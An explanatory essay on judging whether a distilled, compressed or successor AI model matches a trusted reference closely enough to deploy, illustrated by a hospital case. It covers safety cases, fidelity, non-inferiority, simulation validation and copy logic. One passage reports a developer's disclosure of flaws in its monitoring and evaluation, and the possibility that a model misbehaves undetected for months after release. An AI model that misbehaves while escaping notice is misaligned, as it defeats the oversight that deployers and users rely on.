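# When Is a Model Close Enough to a Trusted Reference to Be Deployed?

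## What it means to rely on a trusted reference

Developers often justify deploying an AI model, the candidate, by comparing it with a trusted reference, a model that reviewers have already judged acceptably safe for a stated use. This takes less work than reviewing the candidate from scratch. It can be sound if the two models match in the right ways, which depend on why the reviewers judged the reference safe.

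Suppose a hospital uses a large language model to answer its doctors' questions about diagnosis and treatment. Before the model went live, specialists checked its answers, testers tried to get it to give dangerous advice, and a committee examined how staff would use it on the wards. The model is expensive, and it runs on a cloud provider's computers, so patient data has to leave the hospital. A supplier now offers a much smaller model, trained to imitate the large one. It gets the same score on the medical exam questions that the reviewers used, and it fits on a laptop. The hospital would like to switch to the smaller model without a second review.

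The case is invented, but its parts have real counterparts. *Distilling Knowledge in Gastroenterology* describes a small imitator, developed on pathology reports from the Mayo Clinic in the United States, that sorts polyps into four types. In *Efficient information extraction using LLMs and knowledge distillation*, a study of health communication about human papillomavirus, the imitator scored 0.74 and the original 0.77 on F1, a measure that combines how many of the relevant items a model finds with how many of its finds are correct. The difference was not statistically significant, but the imitator did better than the original on five individual labels and worse on others.

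### How a candidate can be related to its reference

The hospital's small model was made by distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. A candidate can also be derived from a reference in other ways, and each way leaves the two models with different things in common. Much depends on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model computes.

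| Candidate | How it comes about | Weights | Data and method | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | A student imitates the reference's outputs | Its own, usually fewer | The reference's answers serve as training data; the method differs | Often a different one |
| Compressed | Someone stores the reference's weights at lower precision, or removes some | Approximations of the reference's | Same, plus the compression step | Either |
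| Retrained | Someone runs the same recipe again from a new random start | Its own | Same | Usually the same |
| Further trained | Training continues from the reference's weights | The reference's, then altered | Same, plus new data and a new stage | Either |
| Successor | The developer builds its next model, usually a more capable one | Usually its own | Overlapping data, similar method | Same |

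Real products mix these relations. In *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) present small medical models meant to run on laptops and phones, so that patient records can stay on the device. They started from the weights of Qwen3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained them further on reasoning written by Baichuan-M3-235B, a medical model with 235 billion weights from another company, and then compressed the result. At one common setting, compression cut the file size by more than two thirds and changed the average score by less than a point, but a harsher setting lowered scores sharply.

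A hospital considering such a model could name at least three references: the Qwen3 model it started from, the Baichuan model it imitates, and its own uncompressed version. A safety review of each would support a different comparison. The larger MedPsy model also matches the average exam score of Google's MedGemma-27B, although the two share neither starting weights nor a teacher, so equal scores don't show that models have a shared origin. A shared origin gives some reason to expect similar behaviour, but someone still has to measure it.

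### What the review established

Reviewers in safety-critical industries often set out their reasons in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given setting. It has four parts: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers presume the system unsafe until persuaded otherwise. Some claims in a safety case are load-bearing, meaning that the conclusion fails if they are false. In the hospital's case, these probably include the claim that the model tells the doctor to call a specialist when it is unsure, but not the claim that it writes in full sentences.

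The scope of the verdict matters as much as the evidence for it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, quotes a British defence standard that ties the verdict to "a given application in a given environment". Medical regulators use a similar idea, the context of use, which the US Food and Drug Administration defined in draft guidance of January 2025 as the specific role and scope of a model in addressing a question, according to Mondaq's *FDA publishes its first draft guidance on use of artificial intelligence*. For a model that converses with people and operates software, the context must include the task, the users, the tools, the safeguards and the stakes. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that safety is a property of this whole arrangement, including the people in it, and that examining the model alone cannot establish it. In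 the hospital, the large model is safe partly because a pharmacist checks every dose.

A safety case draws on what engineers call verification and validation. Verification checks that a model was built as specified, or in the words of *A Unified Framework for Structured Flow Modeling* (2026), "Did we build the system right?" Validation checks that a model represents its target well enough for a stated use. The standard definition, which *From FAIR to CURE* (2025) repeats for models in biology, judges accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses". The hospital's supplier could fully verify its student, confirming the right data, settings and file on the laptop, and the student could still give poor advice.

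Comparing a model with a reference is a shortcut to validating it. The student should be measured against good medical practice, but that is hard to write down, so the supplier measures it against the large model instead. This comparison measures fidelity, of which there are two kinds.

Output fidelity is how closely the candidate's outputs match the reference's on given inputs. Researchers often measure it by counting how often the two models' top answers agree. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that this agreement always fell short of 100% in its experiments, even though the teacher and student had the same design. Mechanistic fidelity is how closely the candidate's internal process matches the reference's. Ordinary distillation doesn't directly train for it because the training signal consists only of the teacher's outputs, and the student may arrive at them by another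 route, as *Circuit Distillation* (2025) points out.

A model can give roughly the same outputs as its reference through a very different process. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) retells an old example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, because adding the lengths adds the logarithms. Their answers roughly match a person's, though most people multiply quite differently. This difference hardly matters for the numbers marked on the sticks. But a logarithmic scale has no mark for zero, and someone who had compared the sticks with a person only on ordinary multiplications would not have noticed this limit. Zhao and colleagues conclude more generally that matching outputs may be enough where people can test a model's predictions against results, but that for untried situations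 they need some grounds for thinking the mechanism is right.

Language models can give the same answers for different reasons. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, asked eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and compared how strongly each model leaned towards yes. They then deleted one sentence at a time and compared how far the lean shifted. For the typical pair of models, one model's lean accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other's lean, but its shifts accounted for only 45% of the variation in the other's shifts. For two closely related versions of Meta's Llama model, the figures were 96% and 83%. The shifts are still outputs, and the researchers warn that they do not amount to a complete internal mechanism, but they are closer to the reasons for an answer than the answer itself is.

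### The argument from a trusted reference

The hospital's reasoning, once written out, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reference is acceptably safe in its context of use.
2. The candidate matches the reference in every respect on which that judgment depends.
3. The candidate will have the same context of use.

Therefore the candidate is acceptably safe in that context.

The argument is valid, so any dispute has to be about its premises. The student must match the reference in the respects that the reference's safety case depends on, but it may differ freely in others. Checking for a match therefore requires a list of the respects that matter, which can only come from the safety case. A hospital that approved its large model on general good impressions has no such list to check a student against.

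Each premise can fail by itself. The first to consider is that the reference is safe. Suppose the large model recommends an adult dose of a rarely used drug for small children, and no reviewer asked about that drug. A faithful student will recommend the same dose and pass the comparison, while a student that got the dose right would be marked as a discrepancy. Higher fidelity makes this problem worse, because the student will reproduce the error more reliably.

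Using a model over time exposes some faults of this kind, but not all. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic discloses that it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk at that level of capability. It also acknowledges that a model could in principle misbehave only in ways that go unnoticed for many months after release, though it thinks this is very unlikely for its earlier models.

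A student model can also match its teacher on a measure that misses capabilities that matter in use. People often see that the two have similar headline scores and conclude that they are also similar in those other capabilities, which does not follow. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) calls this mistake the retention assumption. For assistants in high-risk fields, Wang's list of such capabilities includes knowing when to decline a question, staying within scope and referring a case onward. Multiple-choice exams generally reward an answer to every question, so the hospital cannot learn from an equal exam score whether the student still tells a doctor to call a specialist.

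Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, found a divergence like this in medicine. They trained a small Qwen3 model, the student, on exam solutions written by a much larger DeepSeek model, the teacher. The student's accuracy, scored on the most common of its 64 answers to each question, rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, and its confidence tracked its correctness more closely. But when another AI model checked the written reasoning step by step, the share of steps containing a factual error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. Even on questions the student got right both before and after training, the share rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Two clinicians, who labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, each found a rise of about 13 percentage points.

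The exact percentages depend on the judge, but every judge tested found an increase. Distillation does not always have this effect. Mistral-7B, a weaker starting model, reasoned better after the same kind of training. Whether the effect matters to the hospital depends on its safety case. If doctors only look at the suggested diagnosis, the student is an improvement. If they read the explanation to decide whether to believe the diagnosis, which seems more likely, the student has got worse at the only part of its output that could have helped them catch its mistakes.

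A model's good results in one context may not carry over to another, even when the model stays the same. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave three language models ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When members of the public worked through the same scenarios with the same models, they named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group that used its usual methods. Users often told the model too little. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the relevant information. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But both conditions used the same models, so even a candidate identical to its reference may not perform as well with new users.

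New tools also invalidate the premise. If the hospital lets the student enter prescriptions directly, a mistake that a doctor would have read and dismissed becomes an order. Changes like this tend to come one at a time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification, with AI systems that keep changing through further training, new data and wider access to tools. The hospital's reason for switching adds to the problem, since a cheap model on every laptop will probably get more questions from more people, with fewer colleagues watching.

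### Why a better-behaved model may still not be equivalent

A newer model may do better than its predecessor on every safety test and still fall outside the predecessor's safety case, because that case may have relied on the predecessor's inability to do something the newer model can do. Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability argument, in which the developer shows that a system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The argument allows for expected improvements, but the developer has to write a new case if a system exceeds that allowance. AISI likewise considered capability tests sufficient for the models that existed when it wrote, but expected much more capable models to need other arguments.

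Capability also changes what people do with a model. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, meaning roughly that its behaviour best fitted its developer's intentions, yet rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reproduces the company's analogy of a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but may still put clients in greater danger because the guide's skill takes them onto harder climbs. Suppose, for illustration, that an old model does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks and its successor once in 200,000. If people give the successor ten times as many tasks, it will commit five times as many harmful acts, and each may do more damage if the tasks are more consequential.

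Nor does behaviour improve with every release. Anthropic found its later Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview in tests of alignment.

### Why the claim is usually "no worse than"

A deployer usually wants non-inferiority rather than strict equivalence. Non-inferiority is the one-sided claim that the candidate is not worse than the reference by more than a set margin, so the hospital can still accept a student that misses fewer emergencies than the large model did. This equivalence margin is the largest difference that the hospital considers unimportant, and someone has to set it before testing begins. A finding of "no significant difference" does not establish non-inferiority, since a small test can easily miss a large gap.

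The hospital has to make the claim separately for each property it relies on. It might give up two points of exam accuracy for a model that runs on its own machines, but accept no loss on referrals. A single average could hide a loss on one behind a gain on the other. For some properties, more is not better. A student model that sends every patient to a specialist never misses a referral, but it doesn't help the hospital decide who needs one. And suppose the hospital has set an alarm to go off whenever the large model's stated confidence drops below 80%. With the student in its place, the alarm will go off too rarely if the student reports higher confidence than the large model and too often if it reports lower confidence, so the hospital needs a match in both directions.

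## How computational modelling grades agreement between models

Long before anyone could swap one language model for another, researchers who simulate societies, markets and machines had to decide when two models agree. They developed a scale for how closely models match and a method for judging how much evidence a decision needs, but they still disagree about what a match proves.

### Three levels of equivalence

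Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, proposed a three-level scale that other modellers still use. The strongest level is numerical identity, where two models produce exactly the same numbers. Nobody expects this of models with random elements. The next level is distributional equivalence, where statistical tests cannot distinguish one model's spread of results from the other's. The weakest is relational equivalence, where both models show the same pattern, such as a quantity falling as the population grows, even though the figures differ.

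They tried this on two of their own models. Robert Axelrod had written a simulation of how culture spreads across a grid of villages. Each village has a few features, such as dress or language, and each feature takes one of several values. At every step the program picks a village, one of its neighbours and a feature, all at random. If the two villages have the same value for that feature, the first village copies another feature on which they differ. Similar neighbours therefore become more similar, while neighbours with nothing in common never interact. The run stops when every pair of neighbours has either everything or nothing in common, and the researcher counts the cultural regions that remain.

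The other model, Sugarscape, is much richer. Its agents move around looking for sugar, trade, fight and reproduce. To test whether it could produce Axelrod's results, the team fixed the agents in place, put one on every cell and gave them Axelrod's rule for copying culture. They called this docking, by analogy with spacecraft. They left one difference alone because it seemed small. Axelrod's program picked from all the villages each time, so one village might get several turns before another got any, while Sugarscape gave every agent a turn before any agent got a second.

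The tests detected no difference in eleven of twelve comparisons. In the twelfth, on a 20 by 20 grid, Axelrod's model ended with 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape with 9.23. The team suspected that the order of turns caused the difference, which went away when they changed Sugarscape's order to match. Even before this change, the models were relationally equivalent on the result Axelrod found most interesting, that a 20 by 20 grid ends up with fewer regions than a 10 by 10 grid.

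The eleven passes are weaker evidence than they sound. In five of them, both models ended with a single culture every time. In another, the averages were 3.2 and 5.3, but with only ten runs per model, the results varied too much for the test to detect a difference. Axtell and colleagues noted that if passing means finding no difference, researchers have an incentive to run fewer simulations. An equivalence margin removes this incentive, because a small sample then makes it harder to pass.

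Passing a comparison also shows only that two models agree on the measures someone chose. Fachada, Lopes and colleagues (2015) explain in *Model-independent comparison of simulation output* that researchers compare selected summaries of the output, and that they should choose these summaries to suit the model's purpose.

### The same levels for two language models

Two language models are numerically identical if they give the same probability to every possible next word after any text. An exact copy running on the same hardware and software can achieve this, though rounding differences between machines may prevent it. A compressed, retrained or distilled model won't achieve it.

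To test for distributional equivalence, the hospital could ask each model the same question about chest pain 200 times. The answers will vary, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The models match on this question if they recommend a specialist about equally often. The hospital has to check this for each kind of case, because a student that refers too few heart patients and too many patients with sore throats could have the same overall referral rate as the large model.

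Relational equivalence might mean that both models refer more patients as symptoms get worse and are more cautious with infants than with adults. This could be enough for a researcher who studies what makes models cautious, but it shouldn't be enough for the hospital, because the student model could preserve this pattern while referring half as many patients as the reference at every level of severity.

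### A market model that was hard to replicate

In *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild an influential 2016 simulation by Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman. The simulation models trading in one asset on one or two exchanges. With two exchanges, ordinary traders may see the combined prices only after a delay, and a faster trader can profit from price gaps between the exchanges. Wah and Wellman had published the traders' average gains but not how much the gains varied, so the replicators could check only whether the averages matched. Matching averages is a stricter test than relational equivalence but a weaker one than distributional equivalence.

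Before using any test, the researchers checked it by comparing their own model with itself under different random numbers. A standard t-test should have reported a false mismatch about 5% of the time, but it did so 17% to 49% of the time, depending on the setting. The t-test treats the target average as exact, although that average also comes from a sample. A resampling method gave false alarms in 5% to 8% of trials, so they used it instead. Developers of language models could likewise compare the reference with itself before comparing it with a candidate.

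The rebuilt model matched the published averages in all three settings with one exchange but in none of the 29 settings with two. The replicators then tested code that the original research group had released with a later paper. It reproduced the later paper's results in seven of eight experiments but didn't match the 2016 averages in any setting. The two versions shared a name and a developer but behaved differently, probably because the group had changed the program between the studies.

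The replicators got the best match by putting one rule from the released code into their own model. This hybrid reproduced most of the published patterns, but its averages still didn't match wherever there was a delay. The rule governs when a trader accepts a price on offer instead of holding out for a better one. The replicators had read the original paper's two-sentence description of it to mean that traders look at both exchanges and pay the quoted price. In the released code, traders look only at their own exchange and offer the full amount the asset is worth to them.

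Wah and Wellman had reported mixed effects from splitting trade between two exchanges. But under the replicators' reading of this detail, the split sped up trades in every experiment and left traders better off in most.

### When different mechanisms give the same outputs

The two versions of the rule lead to the same trades when there is only one exchange, so comparing them only in that setting would have shown an almost perfect match. In the first of the three simulated markets, traders gained 10,425 on average under either version with one exchange. With two exchanges, a delay of 100 time steps and the fast trader present, they gained 11,087 under the replicators' version and 4,886 under the released one.

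Modellers call it equifinality when different mechanisms produce the same outputs. As with the sticks that multiply, the difference matters only when someone uses the model outside the conditions the modellers tested. For example, a trader on a single exchange would lose nothing if the modeller had picked the wrong rule.

The systems theorist Bernard Zeigler drew a related distinction between three kinds of validity in his 1976 book *Theory of Modelling and Simulation*. A model has replicative validity if it matches data already collected from the real system. It has predictive validity if its predictions match data collected later. It has structural validity if it also produces its behaviour the way the real system does.

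If the hospital's student reproduces the large model's answers to the questions the student was trained on, it has replicative validity, with the large model standing in for the real system. If it also matches on questions written afterwards, that is evidence of predictive validity and rules out simple memorisation. But new questions often resemble the old ones, and a student can match on both sets and still fail on an unfamiliar kind of case. Structural validity, which corresponds to mechanistic fidelity, would give the hospital some reason to expect a match on unfamiliar cases too. It is also the hardest to show, and researchers have found that neural networks can produce the same outputs through different internal processes.

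A model's behaviour may change suddenly outside the tested range. Istrate (2021), in *Models we Can Trust*, points out that some findings hold up to a critical value of a parameter and then fail. He gives a toy example in which every agent prefers state A to state B and switches to A when its turn comes. The conclusion that all the agents will end up in A fails if agents have even a tiny chance of choosing B by mistake, or if one agent never gets a turn. Istrate recommends searching for conditions that break a conclusion and then restating the conclusion so that it holds under them. He also wants modellers to adapt formal tools such as bisimulation, a strict definition of when two systems behave alike. The hospital could apply his advice by looking for questions on which the two models disagree, which would probably teach it more than testing another thousand typical questions.

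Two models that agree may no longer agree once a feature is switched on, just as they may not agree on a new kind of question. After Axtell and colleagues had matched the two culture models with the agents fixed in place, they let 100 agents move around Sugarscape. The average number of cultures at the end fell from about 21 to 1.1. Likewise, a hospital that compares two language models with their tools switched off learns little about how they compare with the tools on.

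### How much evidence a decision needs

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how good a physics-based model of a medical device must be for a particular job. The amount of evidence required depends on what could go wrong if people rely on the model.

The modeller first states the question of interest, which is the decision or concern the model is meant to address. The modeller then defines the context of use, including what other evidence people will consider alongside the model's output. The next step is to rate model influence and decision consequence separately. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do, regardless of how people use the model in reaching it. Together they make up the model risk. Finally, the modeller sets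 credibility goals for how rigorous each kind of evidence must be, with more demanding goals for higher risk.

The US Food and Drug Administration works through two invented cases in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). In one, a drug under trial can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which participants may go home after a dose and which must stay for 24 hours of monitoring. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the model risk is high. In the other, an AI model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are. The consequence is again high, since a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the risk medium.

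The same steps work for replacing one language model with another. The table applies them to two jobs the hospital might give the student, with goals chosen for illustration.

| Step | Appointment letters | Referrals at night |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Does this letter give the right time and place? | Does this patient need a specialist tonight? |
| Context of use | The model drafts the letter and a clerk checks it against the booking system | The model advises a junior doctor when no specialist is on the ward |
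| Model influence | Low | High |
| Decision consequence | Low: a patient misses a routine appointment | High: an emergency goes untreated |
| Credibility goals | On a few hundred past letters, at most two more errors per hundred than the large model | Almost no extra missed referrals for any type of emergency, plus tests on rare cases and trials with junior doctors |

The ratings depend on judgment, as FDA acknowledges, and two reviewers could disagree about them. They also need revisiting when the model changes. If the clerk stops checking the letters because the new model seems so reliable, the model's influence goes from low to high, even though the letters and the possible harm are the same.

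FDA recognises V&V 40 as a standard for medical devices, and in November 2023 it issued guidance on judging the credibility of simulations in device applications. Approving a device by comparing it with an approved one is a separate route. The AI cases above come from the January 2025 draft, which FDA described as its first guidance on AI in developing drugs and biological products. Under the draft, a company should first define the question and the context and assess the risk, as in V&V 40. It should then plan its evidence, carry out the plan, document the results and any departures from the plan, and decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

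The draft covers AI that produces evidence for regulatory decisions about drugs, so it wouldn't apply to the hospital's assistant. An assistant that counts as a medical device would come under other rules. The FDA has asked for comments on a "competency-based approach" for devices that use generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

Nearly two years on, the guidance still appears to be a draft. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, described it as a draft in February, as did Vaibhavi M. (2026), in the trade news item *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI Model Credibility*, in September. Between those months, the agency lost its commissioner and its chief AI officer. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, says these departures have made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. In November, FDA (2026) listed a regulatory framework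 for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI, as a key priority. Even a final version of the guidance would contain recommendations, which companies could meet in other ways.

### Whether validation is possible

In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. By their definitions, verifying a model means establishing that it is true, while validating it can mean only establishing that it is legitimate. They objected that modellers often used the two words interchangeably. Natural systems are open, meaning that scientists never know all the inputs and that conditions can change. A groundwater model may match every measurement so far because two of its errors cancel out, and a different model might have matched just as well. In their view, a successful prediction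 confirms a model to some degree but never establishes that it is correct.

A hospital is an open system too. New drugs and diseases appear, and doctors phrase their questions in ways that no tester thought of.

Engineers usually reply that they are trying to show that a model's fidelity is sufficient for a declared use, not that the model is true. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, describe this as the established practice for safety-critical simulators. Fachada and colleagues give a statistical reason for this standard. A model only approximates its target, so a test of whether the two are identical will almost always find that they aren't. It's more useful to estimate the size of the difference and then ask whether it's large enough to matter.

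This reply addresses the complaint about truth, but only partly addresses the one about open systems. A declared use such as "answering doctors' questions" includes questions that nobody has asked yet, and because of equifinality, models that agreed on past questions may disagree on these. The reply works best when the declared use is narrow and testers can sample most of it, as with the appointment letters.

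*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends simulations against a different worry, that no person can follow all the steps of a large computation. If belief in a result required checking each step, scientists could hardly ever justify believing a simulation. Durán and Formanek argue for computational reliabilism, the view that people may trust a result when the process that produced it is reliable, much as they trust a thermometer without knowing how it works. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge.

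It suits neural networks, whose computations are also too long for anyone to check, but it is of limited help in judging a replacement. Validation is one of its four sources, so it cannot settle by itself whether validation is possible. The hospital's large model may have a two-year history of successful use, but the student has none. That history supports trusting the student only if the same reliable process produced both models, which is much easier to argue for a retrained copy than for a distilled one.

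### How a trained network differs from a simulation

These methods come from a field where modellers write down how a model works and what it represents. Axtell and colleagues could remove a mismatch by changing how Sugarscape ordered its turns, and Ratliff-Crain and colleagues could swap one trading rule and rerun the market. Nobody can edit the hospital's student this way, because training set its billions of weights without anyone writing a rule for when to refer a patient. Axelrod's model represents the spread of culture, but a general-purpose language model isn't supposed to represent any single system, so the hospital also has to choose a target for it.

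Oefinger and colleagues face this problem with world models, which learn from recorded data to predict how an environment will respond to an action. Some generate video of what a car's camera would record if the car braked or turned, and developers use them to test driving software. Usually the simulator in such a test is trusted because engineers built it from known physics and checked it against measurements. When the simulator is a trained network, it needs checking before developers can rely on its test results. Oefinger and colleagues call this the trust inversion.

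Learned driving simulators are still judged by whether they are faithful enough for a declared use. When that use is testing driving software, realistic video isn't enough, because the test depends on how the simulated world responds to the software's actions. The simulator's predictions are least reliable for actions that human drivers rarely take, since the training data mostly record human driving. Operating limits are still declared too, but while engineers set an ordinary simulator's limits by design, a learned simulator's limits depend on its training data and have to be estimated statistically.

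These principles form the basis of a ladder of five levels. At L0, the video only looks coherent. At L1, different actions lead to different outcomes. At L2, the outcomes are valid within a declared range of conditions and length of time, and the simulator detects and refuses anything outside those limits. At L3, testers can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or from the driving software. At L4, good results in simulation predict good results on the road. Simulation results count as evidence of safety only at this level.

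Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving world models, Vista and Epona. The one that generated better video was worse at following the commanded actions. This shows that a more realistic simulator can be less useful, though two models are too few to establish a general rule. The higher levels are still only proposals. L2 needs a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and no general method yet does this across different kinds of robot.

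For the hospital's student, fluent answers and a good exam score are roughly equivalent to L0. But the hospital can still put any question to its large model and compare the answers. Testers of driving software often have nothing to compare with, because a world model generates futures that nobody recorded. If the hospital has permission to keep sending the data to the cloud, it can also keep the large model running for some months after the switch and compare the two models' answers to a sample of doctors' real questions.

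## What can be proved about copies of a trusted system

If the hospital runs its large model and the student side by side for some months, it can compare them only on the questions doctors ask in that time. A proof could also cover questions nobody has asked yet. Logicians have worked out which guarantees about a system also hold for its copies, and computer scientists have written programs that try to prove that two neural networks agree. The logicians' results apply to systems of any size, but the programs mostly work on small networks.

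### Three kinds of copy

In *The Logic of Identity and Copy for Computational Artefacts*, Angius and Primiero (2018) classify copies by what their specifications allow them to do. An exact copy can do everything the original can and nothing else. A Pascal program and a C program that both compute factorials can be exact copies even though their code differs. An inexact copy can do everything the original can, and more. An approximate copy can do some of what the original can, and may also do things the original can't.

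If the hospital runs the same weights on a second computer, it should get an exact copy, apart from rounding. A successor that kept all of the old model's behaviours and only added new ones would be an inexact copy, though real successors usually lose some behaviours too. The student is an approximate copy.

### Why a copy that does more can lose a guarantee

In a later paper, Angius and Primiero (2023), in *Copying Safety and Liveness Properties of Computational Artefacts*, use the control software of a microwave oven to show which guarantees a copy keeps. This simplified version leaves out their two error states:

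| State | Power | Door | Microwaves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Off | Closed | Off | Open, Ready |
| Open | Off | Open | Off | Idle |
| Ready | On | Closed | Off | Idle, Cooking |
| Cooking | On | Closed | On | Ready |

The oven should never produce microwaves while its door is open. The original software obeys this rule because no sequence of steps from Idle leads to a state where the door is open and the microwaves are on. Suppose a manufacturer copies the software and adds a state called Stirring. Opening the door during Cooking can now lead to Stirring, where the microwaves stay on. The copy can still do everything the original could, so it is an inexact copy, but it breaks the rule. The original's guarantee doesn't carry over because it covered only what the original could do, and the copy can do more.

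An inexact copy does inherit the original's violations, because it can follow every path the original can. If the original had the Stirring state, every inexact copy would have it too.

Guarantees pass from the copy back to the original. If an inexact copy of a microwave oven is proved never to produce microwaves with the door open, the original never does either, because the copy can do everything the original can. Angius and Primiero show that this holds for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and for liveness properties, which require that something good keeps happening.

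An inexact copy may still be safe. In Angius and Primiero's example, the copy lets people open the door when the oven is on but not cooking. This leads to an error state with the microwaves off, so the rule still holds. To confirm that a copy is safe, someone has to check only what it adds to the original. Angius and Primiero's algorithm finds the copy's states that match nothing in the original and checks those. If the rule fails, the algorithm also returns a sequence of steps that breaks the rule.

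The original's guarantee applies to an approximate copy only for the behaviour that the two systems share. The copy can also avoid a violation that occurs in the original, for example by omitting the Stirring state.

If the hospital's next model differs only in being able to enter prescriptions, reviewers could concentrate on what happens when it enters them. But training a model to do something new usually changes its other behaviour too, and then reviewers can't tell which parts they can skip.

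### Four ways for a copy to be trustworthy

A typical language model gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so in principle it could produce any text. How likely each answer is therefore matters more than whether the model can produce it.

*Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) compares these probabilities. In its example, a bank's model, M1, estimates how likely loan applicants are to default. M1 performs well but discriminates against some applicants by ethnicity and marital status. The bank trains M2 on the same data with different settings, and trains M3 using M1's design on a local branch's data. The paper treats both as copies of M1 and defines four ways a copy can be trustworthy relative to its original.

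Each definition concerns one prediction about one applicant. All but the strictest definition require someone to choose first which outcomes are relevant. Suppose the model sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk, and the bank cares most about not missing high-risk ones. The table gives invented probabilities for one applicant, with high risk as the only relevant outcome.

| Model | What the copy must satisfy | Low | Medium | High |
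|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Justifiably trustworthy copy | Every outcome has the same probability as in the original | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Equally trustworthy copy | Every relevant outcome has the same probability | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Weakly trustworthy copy | Every relevant outcome has at least the same probability, and both models give zero to the same outcomes, if any | 55% | 30% | 15% |
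| Almost trustworthy copy | Every relevant outcome has at least the same probability | 80% | 0% | 20% |

A justifiably trustworthy copy meets all four definitions. Equal and weak trustworthiness each imply almost trustworthiness, but neither implies the other. For example, an equally trustworthy copy can rule out medium risk altogether, which a weakly trustworthy copy cannot. A weakly trustworthy copy can, however, raise the probability of high risk. If the bank counts all three outcomes as relevant, the four definitions are equivalent, because the probabilities add up to 100% and none can rise unless another falls.

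"Trustworthy" here means only that the copy stands in the right relation to its original, so a justifiably trustworthy copy of M1 would discriminate exactly as M1 does. The two weakest notions resemble non-inferiority with a margin of zero and set no upper limit. A copy that rated every applicant as certain to default would still be almost trustworthy. Ceragioli and Primiero have milder cases in mind, such as a model that slightly overestimates the severity of a patient's hepatitis and so prompts further tests.

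A match can also be evidence of where a good property came from. Suppose the bank trusts a model that seems unbiased, but doesn't know whether its fairness comes from the learning algorithm or from the data. It trains a different algorithm on the same data and gets the same predictions for one applicant. This gives the bank some reason to think the fairness comes from the data. A match on one applicant is weak evidence, so Ceragioli and Primiero recommend repeating the comparison with other algorithms and other applicants.

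All four relations still hold after repeated copying. For example, if M3 is a weakly trustworthy copy of M2, and M2 is a weakly trustworthy copy of M1, then M3 is a weakly trustworthy copy of M1. If the bank judged different outcomes relevant at different steps, the result covers only those it judged relevant at every step.

However, two chains of copies that start from identical models can drift apart. Suppose both chains start with the original in the table. Each copying in the first chain moves half of the remaining medium-risk probability to high risk, and each copying in the second moves a third. After two copyings, the first chain's model gives the applicant a 32.5% probability of high risk, and the second's gives about 26.7%. Each model is a weakly trustworthy copy of the one before it, yet Ceragioli and Primiero prove that two such chains may never agree again. The bank therefore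 can't justify swapping one chain's model for the other's just because both descend from the same original.

### How small differences add up

These relations hold across a chain of copies because they allow no margin of error. A copy's probability must equal the original's, or be at least as high. In practice, the hospital has to allow some margin.

Suppose the large model refers 95% of emergencies, and the hospital accepts any release that is at most 2 percentage points worse than the one before. The next five releases could refer 93%, 91%, 89%, 87% and 85%. Each would pass, but the fifth would be 10 points below the model that the specialists reviewed. If every release is within ε of the one before, the nth release is guaranteed only to be within n × ε of the reviewed model.

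Ten points is the worst case after five releases. If each release moved performance 2 points up or down at random, the typical difference would be about 4.5 points. But a supplier that makes each release smaller and cheaper will probably change performance in the same direction every time.

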